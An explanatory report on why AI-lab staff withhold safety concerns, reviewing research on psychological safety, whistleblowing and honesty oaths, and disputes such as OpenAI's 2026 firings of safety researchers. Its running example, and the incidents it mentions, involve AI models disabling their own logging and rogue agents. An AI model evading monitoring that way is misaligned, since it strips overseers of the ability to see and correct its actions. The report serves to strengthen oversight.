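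The letter can't show that leaders influenced anyone, because the signers were self-selected and many may have held these views for years. Leaders and staff could also have signed independently in response to the same recent events. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only a week earlier, and at least one signer, Walker Smith of Meta, cited it as a warning.

Signing the statement also differs from being candid about safety problems inside a lab. Signers described a risk that the whole industry shares and asked the government to act. They did not have to tell their managers that a particular model had switched off its own logging. An employee could sign sincerely and still leave awkward transcripts out of a report.

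A lab could learn more by randomly choosing some teams and asking their leads to begin a meeting by describing a safety problem they themselves had missed or reported late. It could then compare how many known problems those teams and the other teams report. With just 20 teams in each group, however, the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if it were large, about 0.9 standard deviations.

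## Finding out why staff keep safety concerns to themselves

A research lead who talks openly about a past mistake will get more reports only if staff were waiting for that kind of signal. An engineer who says nothing about three odd transcripts could have at least five reasons. They may fear that the lead will hold a report against them, or expect the lead to thank them and change nothing. They may doubt that three transcripts prove anything. They may not want to make trouble for the teammate who wrote the logging code. Or they may own shares that will be worth more if the model ships on time.

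The lead sees the same silence in every case, but what would end it depends on the reason.

| Reason for silence | What would make a report more likely |
|---|---|
| Fear of harm | A way to report that nobody can trace |
| Belief that nothing will change | Seeing an earlier report lead to a change |
| Doubt about the evidence | A knowledgeable colleague who will check the transcripts |
| Loyalty to the team | Confidence that teammates won't get the blame |
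| Financial stake | Pay that doesn't depend on the launch |

A lab can use these differences to work out why its staff stay silent. If it opens an untraceable channel and reports don't increase, either staff don't trust the channel or fear wasn't the main obstacle. Asking staff directly is less reliable, because it's easier to admit to being unsure than to wanting a bonus. Most of the research compares teams or companies without changing anything, so it can show that a reason is plausible but not how much silence it causes.

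### Hospital units that reported more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn. She found that hospital units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have *more* detected drug errors, with a correlation of 0.74. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patient charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. The coaching ratings came from a separate survey answered by 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists.

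Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends on both how many mistakes people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose an open unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while a fearful unit makes 30 and reports 20%. The open unit would record 16 errors and the fearful one 6, so the safer unit would look almost three times as dangerous.

She had some evidence for this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because someone volunteered them, but for errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. If the well-led units had really made more mistakes, that should have been clearer in the charts. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, that ranking closely matched the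 error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey item closest to fear was about whether people hold mistakes against those who make them. Units where staff saw less of this had more detected errors, but the correlation was only 0.44 and not significant. The study is therefore a good reason not to trust error counts, but weaker evidence that fear keeps people quiet.

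Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, developed the idea further by studying 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, which include admitting errors and raising problems. Psych Safety, in its summary of the paper, stresses that this differs from being close-knit, because close-knit teams can suppress disagreement. Loyalty can have the same effect, so a team whose members like and protect one another may still keep awkward transcripts to itself.

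Later hospital research has produced mixed results. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective outcomes, and most participants were nurses in the United States. Five studies found a significant relationship, but not always in the direction Edmondson's explanation would suggest. In a study of 318 hospital employees in 47 groups, teams with higher psychological safety reported fewer errors, and a Belgian study of nurses found the same. Those teams may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have resolved them in conversation without reporting them.

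So a lab can't judge a team's candor from the number of incident reports alone. It needs an independent count of problems to compare with the reports, like the one the charts provided in the hospitals.

### Warnings that fall short of harm

Staff may also keep quiet because they doubt their own evidence, a separate obstacle that feeling safe may do little to remove. Montgomery and colleagues describe a study by Jung and colleagues (2021), which gave 78 staff in a radiation oncology department five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker. The scenarios ranged from a remote problem to one that came close to harming the patient. Staff with higher psychological safety were more willing to report, and this link was stronger the closer the scenario came to harm.

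The engineer's three transcripts are more like the remote scenarios, because nothing has gone wrong yet. If the same pattern holds in AI labs, making people feel safe would help least with early warnings, which give leaders the most time to act. The hospital data also suggest that people who feel safe don't necessarily file reports. Doctors had the highest psychological safety in the department but were less likely than colleagues in other professions to use the reporting system.

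Doubt is also sometimes reasonable. An engineer who suspects a logging bug may well be right, and a lab that treats every suspicion as an emergency will soon stop reading the reports. The useful remedy is a colleague who can check the transcripts that afternoon, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between raising an alarm and saying nothing.

### Bad news in software projects

Software projects have more in common with an AI lab than hospital wards do, because they have launch dates and even honest people find it hard to tell how a project is going. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) recounts the failure of CONFIRM, a $125 million reservation system that Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and a technology partner tried to build together. Senior managers claimed to be surprised when they learned its true state and blamed employees for not telling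 them sooner.

An earlier study estimated that 60% of status reports on high-risk software projects are biased, with optimistic distortions twice as common as pessimistic ones. But the estimate came from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers. The researchers did not compare real reports with the actual state of projects, so the 60% shouldn't be treated as a measured rate.

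Laboratory experiments can separate the reasons for silence more cleanly. Keil and colleagues review a series in which participants read about a troubled project and said whether they would report the bad news. Their answers changed with the organization's climate, time pressure, who was at fault and whether they could shift the blame. But the participants had no job, teammates or bonus at risk, and people often don't do what they say they would.

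Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009), in *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, surveyed 561 project managers about how they reported to their executives. Selective reporting was related to the executive's power, the quality of the executive's communication and the manager's trust in the executive. The link with power suggests fear, and the link with trust may too, but a manager could also distrust an executive because past warnings had led to no action. A single survey can't separate fear from a belief that speaking up is useless, and managers may not admit to distorting their own reports.

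Iacovou has emphasized employees' belief that speaking up won't change anything. He told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who don't take warnings seriously "risk creating a climate of silence" in which employees become even more reluctant to bring bad news. Two OpenAI employees warned about monitoring, and the answer they say they got could have had this effect on their colleagues.

The closest evidence on loyalty comes from Keil and colleagues' fieldwork. They held 118 interviews with 95 people connected to nine software projects in one US state. An independent board was auditing all nine projects. Some project teams felt that the auditors were unfair and added nothing of value, and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive.

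A team in that position is protecting itself from outsiders, so fear and loyalty are hard to separate. The board also sponsored the research and had rated eight of the nine projects as in good shape when the researchers chose them. The interviews show how auditing can backfire but don't measure how often it does.

### Stock options and employee whistleblowing

A financial stake is easier to measure than fear or loyalty, because companies disclose the stock options they grant. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied options given to ordinary employees in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises. If a company is inflating its accounts, an employee with many options has a reason not to expose it.

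The researchers examined 784 cases from 1996 to 2011, involving 663 companies, in which shareholders sued over alleged misreporting. During the alleged misreporting, companies where an employee went to regulators or the media granted options equal to an average of 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44%, or 78% more, at companies where no employee did so. Employees at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, 6.14% of shares compared with 3.47% (Posner 2016).

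Companies accused of misreporting granted more options than others, averaging 2.49% during the alleged violations compared with 1.62% in a control group. Call and colleagues argue that managers were giving employees an incentive to keep quiet. But more than half of that gap existed before the violations began, when the accused companies were already granting 2.17%, so they may just have been companies that tend to pay in options.

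The comparison between companies with and without whistleblowers has a similar weakness, because the two groups could differ in size, industry or how well employees understood the accounts. A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial", and the researchers also used the word "circumstantial". Rajgopal was less cautious in a press release. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) quotes him as saying that even a small increase in stock incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

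Equity could also encourage staff to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that people who own part of a company should want to stop fraud before it gets out of control and destroys their investment. The same could be true of a lab employee who believes that a hidden safety problem will end in disaster. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on timing, because someone who can sell shares soon after a launch gains from the launch and may avoid a later fall in the share price.

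The study also counted only complaints that went outside the company, so it can't show whether employees with more options told their managers less, which is the question that matters most for candor inside a lab.

### A randomized trial of psychological safety

Companies that worry about staff staying silent often try to raise psychological safety. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) tested one way to do this in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*. Working with the pharmaceutical company Sandoz/Novartis, they randomized about 1,000 teams with more than 7,000 employees. In September 2021, the company emailed two groups of managers and asked them to meet one-to-one with each team member every week for six weeks.

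Managers in the "needs" group received a one-page guide to discussing what mattered to each employee personally, such as career hopes or work-life balance. Managers in the "tasks" group received a guide to removing obstacles to good work, such as competing goals. The control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits. Managers could ignore the emails, and the researchers compared the groups as assigned, whether or not managers complied.

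Employees rated how safe they felt sharing feedback with colleagues and whether their team valued different perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Needs group compared with control | Tasks group compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Team psychological safety | +1.8 points | +0.8, not significant |
| Support from the manager | +2.2 points | +0.7, not significant |
| Manager as a role model | +1.9 points | +0.9, not significant |
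| Free to speak one's mind in the company | +0.2, not significant | −0.6, not significant |
| Trust in colleagues across the company | +0.3, not significant | +0.2, not significant |

The 1.8-point gain is 0.16 standard deviations, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. In a team of eight, it is equivalent to one person's score rising by about 15 points while the other seven stay the same. The gain was larger, at 4.4 points, among the third of teams that started lowest. Teams in the top third, which already scored above 90, did not benefit.

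The survey item closest to candor was "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences," and the trial found no change in how employees rated it. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of about 2 points, which would be as large as the effect on team psychological safety. The item also came from a survey about the whole company, so employees may have felt freer to speak with their own manager while their opinion of everyone else stayed the same.

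A more forceful program might achieve more. The emails asked for weekly meetings, but calendar data from a subset of teams show that the needs group held only about a quarter more meetings than a baseline of 1.4 a month. However, the main result covers only about half of the teams, because the company's survey provider released averages only for teams with at least five responses, and a team needed averages from both before and after the program to be included.

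Castro and colleagues' 2025 revision reports that the intervention also made teams seem more innovative to their members, an effect that was not significant in the 2022 version. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, the researchers' article for managers, goes further. Their business school describes it as identifying ways to increase "speaking-up behaviors". The 2022 results don't support that claim, because the study measured what people felt, and the question about speaking freely showed no clear change.

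The trial is evidence that a few emails to managers can slightly improve how safe people feel, especially on teams where they felt unsafe. It is weak evidence that psychological safety training gets more problems reported, because it involved no training and did not count reports. A round of one-to-one meetings in low-scoring teams takes little enough effort that a lab could try it, as long as the lab doesn't treat a better survey score as proof of candor.

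### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI gave departing employees a more direct financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, it used exit documents to threaten people with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The agreement barred former staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed, according to the Vox article that exposed the terms, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI with concerns about its approach to AI risk, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers.

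Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also said he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said OpenAI had released a majority of past employees from the non-disparagement terms.

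OpenAI never enforced the clause, but that is only partly reassuring, because someone who signed to protect their savings and then said nothing would have given the company no reason to enforce it. We also can't tell how many people had something to say.

The clause probably had less effect on internal reporting. It restricted public criticism by people who had left, and the exit documents could hardly have influenced employees who hadn't yet seen them. But former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders what happened to a warning inside a lab, so the terms threatened an important way of checking whether labs are candid.

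### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's message, on June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

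1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, with allowances for trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

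The first two principles address money and fear, and the fourth gives people another option when raising a concern internally has failed. None of them would do much to help an employee who doubts the evidence, and such doubt may be common when a model behaves in a way nobody has seen before. Open criticism might help employees who stay quiet out of loyalty to their team, if it made raising a problem seem less like an accusation.

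According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. A hotline could meet part of the second principle, but the signers wanted anonymity that employees could verify and a route to people outside the company. About half of the signers withheld their names. The letter said that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", so fear of retaliation was at least one stated reason.

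### Research with unwelcome results

A company can also withhold findings that its staff have reported candidly. In December 2025, WIRED reported claims from people close to OpenAI that the company had become more reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, had told colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should also, as a leading AI developer, build solutions to the problems it identified.

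Kwon's answer is a reasonable account of what a company might want from its researchers, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI held back particular results. Even if it did, executives may have read the unpublished studies in full. Selective publication could still harm internal candor indirectly. Researchers who see which findings get published may start choosing questions whose answers the company will welcome, and leaders would then lose information that nobody had deliberately withheld.

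### Speaking to reporters without a name

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

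These people spoke anonymously, but their accounts describe open debates inside the companies, so at least some managers had probably heard the same views. Staff can also voice the general worry under their own names, as Anthropic's alignment lead did in September by writing publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Details of unreleased models are confidential, so an employee with no fear of their manager might still need anonymity to discuss them with a reporter.

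Criticism of executives is harder to explain that way. Employees who think their leaders will put profit first have an obvious reason to withhold their names, especially weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They may also have gone to a reporter because they thought another internal warning would achieve nothing. Mills did not report whether the sources had first taken their concerns to the people who approve releases, so the article doesn't show whether they were afraid to speak up internally or thought it was pointless.

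The reporting also can't show how widespread these views are, because the two dozen people who talked to a reporter are not a random sample and "many" can't be turned into a percentage. The hundreds of Anthropic and OpenAI signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" don't help measure this, because that statement did not call any model too dangerous to release.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts the company. It also pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. If that delay followed a warning from staff, telling employees so would directly counter the belief that speaking up changes nothing.

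## Dismissing or losing staff who raised safety concerns

Employees deciding whether to speak up also look at what happened to colleagues who did. In the week of September 28, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three say this was a pretext.

### What each of them says happened

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says, as Forlini reported, that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody told him which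 messages were the problem or put anything in writing.

Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

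Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email, which had nothing to do with evaluators. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. They wrote that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

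The three published the letter on October 8. They wrote that their abrupt dismissals, and the rumors that followed, had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also denied being the source of a news story about a less monitorable model design, which they said had undermined their work.

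OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

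### The facts that would settle it

Korbak says he lost his job over how he talked to METR, and OpenAI says it dismissed him over how he handled information. Both could be describing the same messages. The main disagreement is about whether the company had clear rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was without precedent and that the company was developing its policies in real time. They also wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he and the company may simply disagree about whether what remained was sensitive.

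On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the firings. OpenAI was also reported that month to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That setting is ambiguous evidence, since many people who care about security use it routinely, but it also deletes messages that could have shown what the researchers sent and might have cleared them.

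The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. The questions included what the three had shared and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

| Fact | Why it matters | Public by the end of October? |
|---|---|---|
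| The written policy and the date it took effect | Shows whether they broke an existing rule or the rule changed around them | No |
| What they shared, and with whom | Shows how much harm the sharing could have done | Partly |
| What their managers had approved | Approval would undercut a charge of misconduct | Only the researchers' side |
| How OpenAI treated others who did the same | Shows whether it enforced the rule selectively | No |
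| Who ordered the investigation, and when | An inquiry that began before they raised concerns could not have been a reaction to them | No |

The second row reads "partly" because of the reported chats with Greenblatt and because, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, since her requests to IT and her message to the executive would be dated.

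How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing would probably be the best evidence of whether it retaliated against the three researchers. Proof that the three broke a policy wouldn't rule out retaliation, because a company can dismiss a critic for a real breach that it would have overlooked in anyone else. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as having fought to let outsiders look at the company's systems. That doesn't show that OpenAI punished them for it, because people who push for outside scrutiny are also the most likely to break a rule about sharing information.

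OpenAI has not cut off METR, which the three had feared it might do, and it included METR in the embedded assessments announced in November. The restrictions on unapproved contact with Apollo's embedded team also set part of the boundary the three had asked for, though probably not where they would have set it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. The closest precedent is the company's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the spring of 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, had been dismissed. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

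In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he later sent the memo to board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. The alleged leak, he said, was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said the company told him the memo was the reason he was being fired instead of just warned again. OpenAI responded that the security concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

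In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautioned that these are the details "at least according to Leopold". If his account is accurate, the document he shared gave the company grounds to act, and his critical memo determined how severely it acted. A reviewer who asked only whether he had shared a confidential document would have missed the memo's effect.

In both this case and the 2026 one, an employee lost his job after sending outsiders material that he believed he had cleared of secrets. Both men considered this normal practice. The similarity doesn't show that OpenAI retaliated either time, but it suggests that the company had at least two years to write a rule on sharing drafts with outside researchers that its safety staff would understand.

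### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about where AI was heading. Nobody disputes that the departure was a resignation. NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack, which happened at a rival company, contributed to the decision. The resignation is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic ignored or punished a warning, and a claim of retaliation would need further support.

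The resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. It came after a summer of incidents with rogue agents, and some executives of top AI companies were also calling for slower development, so it's hard to say how much of the political response was due to one researcher. The response to the OpenAI firings was more specific, because Casar and his colleagues could ask the company to explain its decision.

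Colleagues can draw different lessons from a public resignation. They may conclude that people with serious concerns get a hearing only by leaving, which would make them less likely to use internal channels. Or they may learn that someone can leave, speak freely and be taken seriously, which makes staying silent harder to excuse. In either case the lab loses a person who was willing to raise problems. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote on leaving in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Next Web recounts. His statement gave the public useful information, but he was no longer inside OpenAI to notice odd results.

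### The break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team

A reorganization can weaken the reporting of safety concerns even when no one is punished. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it is undisputed that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

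Nobody appears to have lost a job, so this should not be counted as a dismissal. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. There is no evidence that the company was reacting to anything the team had said.

There is also a reasonable case for the reorganization. A central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about problems sooner. In early August, after the change, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so the company could still act on a warning.

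Staff may no longer know where to send a report that doesn't fit a subject area, such as one about disabled logging. Jain could put such reports together, but only if they reach her. Specialists placed inside product teams may also answer to colleagues who want the launch to go ahead, depending on who sets their pay and priorities. OpenAI has published too little about the arrangement to tell.

Repeatedly dissolving teams could make this worse. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when its leader resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company also broke up that team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. An employee who has seen several of these teams dissolved might reasonably doubt that the next one will last long enough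 to follow up on a report.

### Evidence on retaliation

The best-known figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Among the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

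That number is alarming, but it isn't the chance that an employee who raises a concern will suffer for it, because the study began with frauds that became public. If an accountant warns a manager and the company quietly corrects its books, the case never enters the sample. The percentage also comes from a few dozen people at most, relies on their allegations, and has no comparison with similar employees who stayed silent. It is good evidence that people who expose fraud under their own names often suffer for it, but weak evidence about what happens to an engineer who tells a research lead about three transcripts.

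*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to testing whether the cost of retaliation keeps people quiet. American states pay different unemployment benefits and change them at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, so if fear of dismissal suppresses complaints, raising benefits should lead to more complaints. The paper found this pattern in employees' workplace safety complaints to the federal regulator.

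This design is much better than asking people whether they are afraid, because most employees have no say in their state's benefits. But states may change benefits when working conditions are also changing. The complaints also went to a regulator, so the study can't show whether employees raised more concerns with their own managers.

The size of the effect would not carry over to AI labs, where a few hundred dollars a week is trivial next to the equity at stake, but the reasoning probably does:

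expected cost of speaking up = chance of dismissal × loss if dismissed

Unemployment benefits reduce what employees lose if they are fired for raising safety concerns. Seeing a colleague fired for it makes the remaining staff think they are more likely to be fired too. A hypothetical employee who would lose $2 million in unvested shares, and who puts the chance of being fired at 1%, faces an expected cost of $20,000 for speaking up. If a colleague's firing raises their estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000, although no policy has changed.

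Neither study measured how a colleague's departure affects the people who stay. Korbak and colleagues claim that their dismissals chilled OpenAI's culture. This is plausible, and they had probably heard from people still working there. But they are one side of a dispute, and nobody has published counts of internal safety reports from before and after the firings.

### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

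Colleagues see that a critic has gone, but they rarely see the evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that their company punishes critics. Assume that a company of that kind has a 20% chance of dismissing a well-known critic in a given year, and that a fair company has a 2% chance, because critics sometimes break rules too. After one such dismissal, the engineer's estimate should rise to

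(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 71%

The engineer has made no mistake, and the dismissal may have been entirely fair. With so little information, suspicion is the reasonable response.

An explanation can change this if a retaliating company would struggle to give it. Suppose a fair company would publish specific reasons, checked by an outsider, after 80% of such dismissals, and a company that punishes critics would do so after only 20%. Publishing them would then lower the engineer's estimate that the company punishes critics from 71% to 38%, and failing to publish them would raise it to 91%. A bare statement that the person broke policy would barely change the estimate, because either kind of company would issue one.

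These probabilities are invented, but they show why OpenAI's assurances were unlikely to settle the matter for its staff. The company may have had good reasons to say so little, since a detailed account could expose the information it was trying to protect, and former employees have some claim to privacy.

The firing does more damage if employees don't know what the rule is. Employees who know they can't send infrastructure diagrams to an evaluator can still answer its questions. But if they know only that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, their safest course is to say as little to METR as possible. METR's next contact could easily become slower and more guarded than OpenAI would want.

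But ignoring breaches is also risky. If a lab can't trust its staff with sensitive material, it will show it to fewer of them, and fewer people will be able to notice problems. Labs may also stop inviting evaluators if they expect confidential details to leak through private chats. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI quoted by Nolan, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups at all.

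### How to handle a real breach by someone who has raised concerns

A lab therefore needs to act on a breach in a way that its remaining staff have reason to trust. No one has tested a full procedure for this, so most of the steps below rest on judgement.

1. Write the rule on contact with evaluators before anyone needs it. It should list what staff may share without asking, who can approve the rest, how quickly they must answer, and which messaging apps and deletion settings are allowed. *Basis: judgement, informed by the disputes of 2024 and 2026, which both involved sharing that the employee considered normal.*

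2. If information is at risk, suspend the person's access the same day, but keep paying them and let their equity continue to vest until the review ends. *Basis: indirect evidence. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found more complaints where losing a job cost less, though nobody has tested this measure in a lab.*

3. Give the person written reasons that identify the act, the rule and the date the rule took effect, and let them answer before anyone decides. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and the three learned from rumors of an allegation about a board-level memo that nobody had put to them. *Basis: judgement.*

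4. Have someone outside the person's reporting line review the case, with the power to stop a dismissal. The reviewer should find out when the inquiry began, what managers had approved and how the lab treated others who did the same thing. They should also ask whether the penalty would have been as severe if the person had never raised a concern. *Basis: judgement. The figures from Dyck, Morse and Zingales are a reason to suspect retaliation, but don't show that a reviewer prevents it.*

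5. Tell staff what kind of rule the person broke, that an independent reviewer agreed, and what remains allowed. "You may still answer METR's questions about the incident without asking first" is more useful than a general promise that the company welcomes concerns. *Basis: judgement, supported by the general finding that people report more when they expect it to cost them less.*

The reviewer will sometimes conclude that the breach was real but that the lab would have let it pass if anyone else had committed it. The lab should then give the critic the same penalty that others received, even if that was only a warning, and afterward start enforcing the rule for everyone.

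## Choosing measures that reduce misreporting

Even a lab that treats its critics fairly can have engineers who write "some logging instability" when they know a model disabled its logging. To make that less likely, the lab could ask engineers to promise accuracy, teach the rules better, check some reports against the logs, or stop rewarding people for good results. Most research on such measures involves people who could gain money by lying, so it applies better to misreporting than to withholding.

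### Promising to tell the truth

An honesty oath is a promise to be truthful that a person makes before reporting. The largest test, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many treatments using the same task. It randomly assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to one of 21 oaths or to no oath.

Participants earned money by sorting numbers against the clock and then reported their income. The researchers taxed the reported amount at 35% and gave the tax to the Red Cross. Underreporting carried no penalty. The average player earned 49 pence and could save only about 17 pence by declaring nothing.

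Players who took no oath declared an average of 82.3% of their income, compared with 86.2% for those who took one. The difference is a Cohen's d of 0.09, less than half the 0.2 conventionally considered small. The 21 oaths increased the share declared by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and 10 of them had a statistically significant effect. The table shows some of the wordings.

| What the oath added to a plain promise | Income declared | People who underreported |
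|---|---|---|
| No oath at all | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Nothing (the plain promise) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The specific act of reporting income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| A statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| A statement that false reports take money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| An appeal to earning fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

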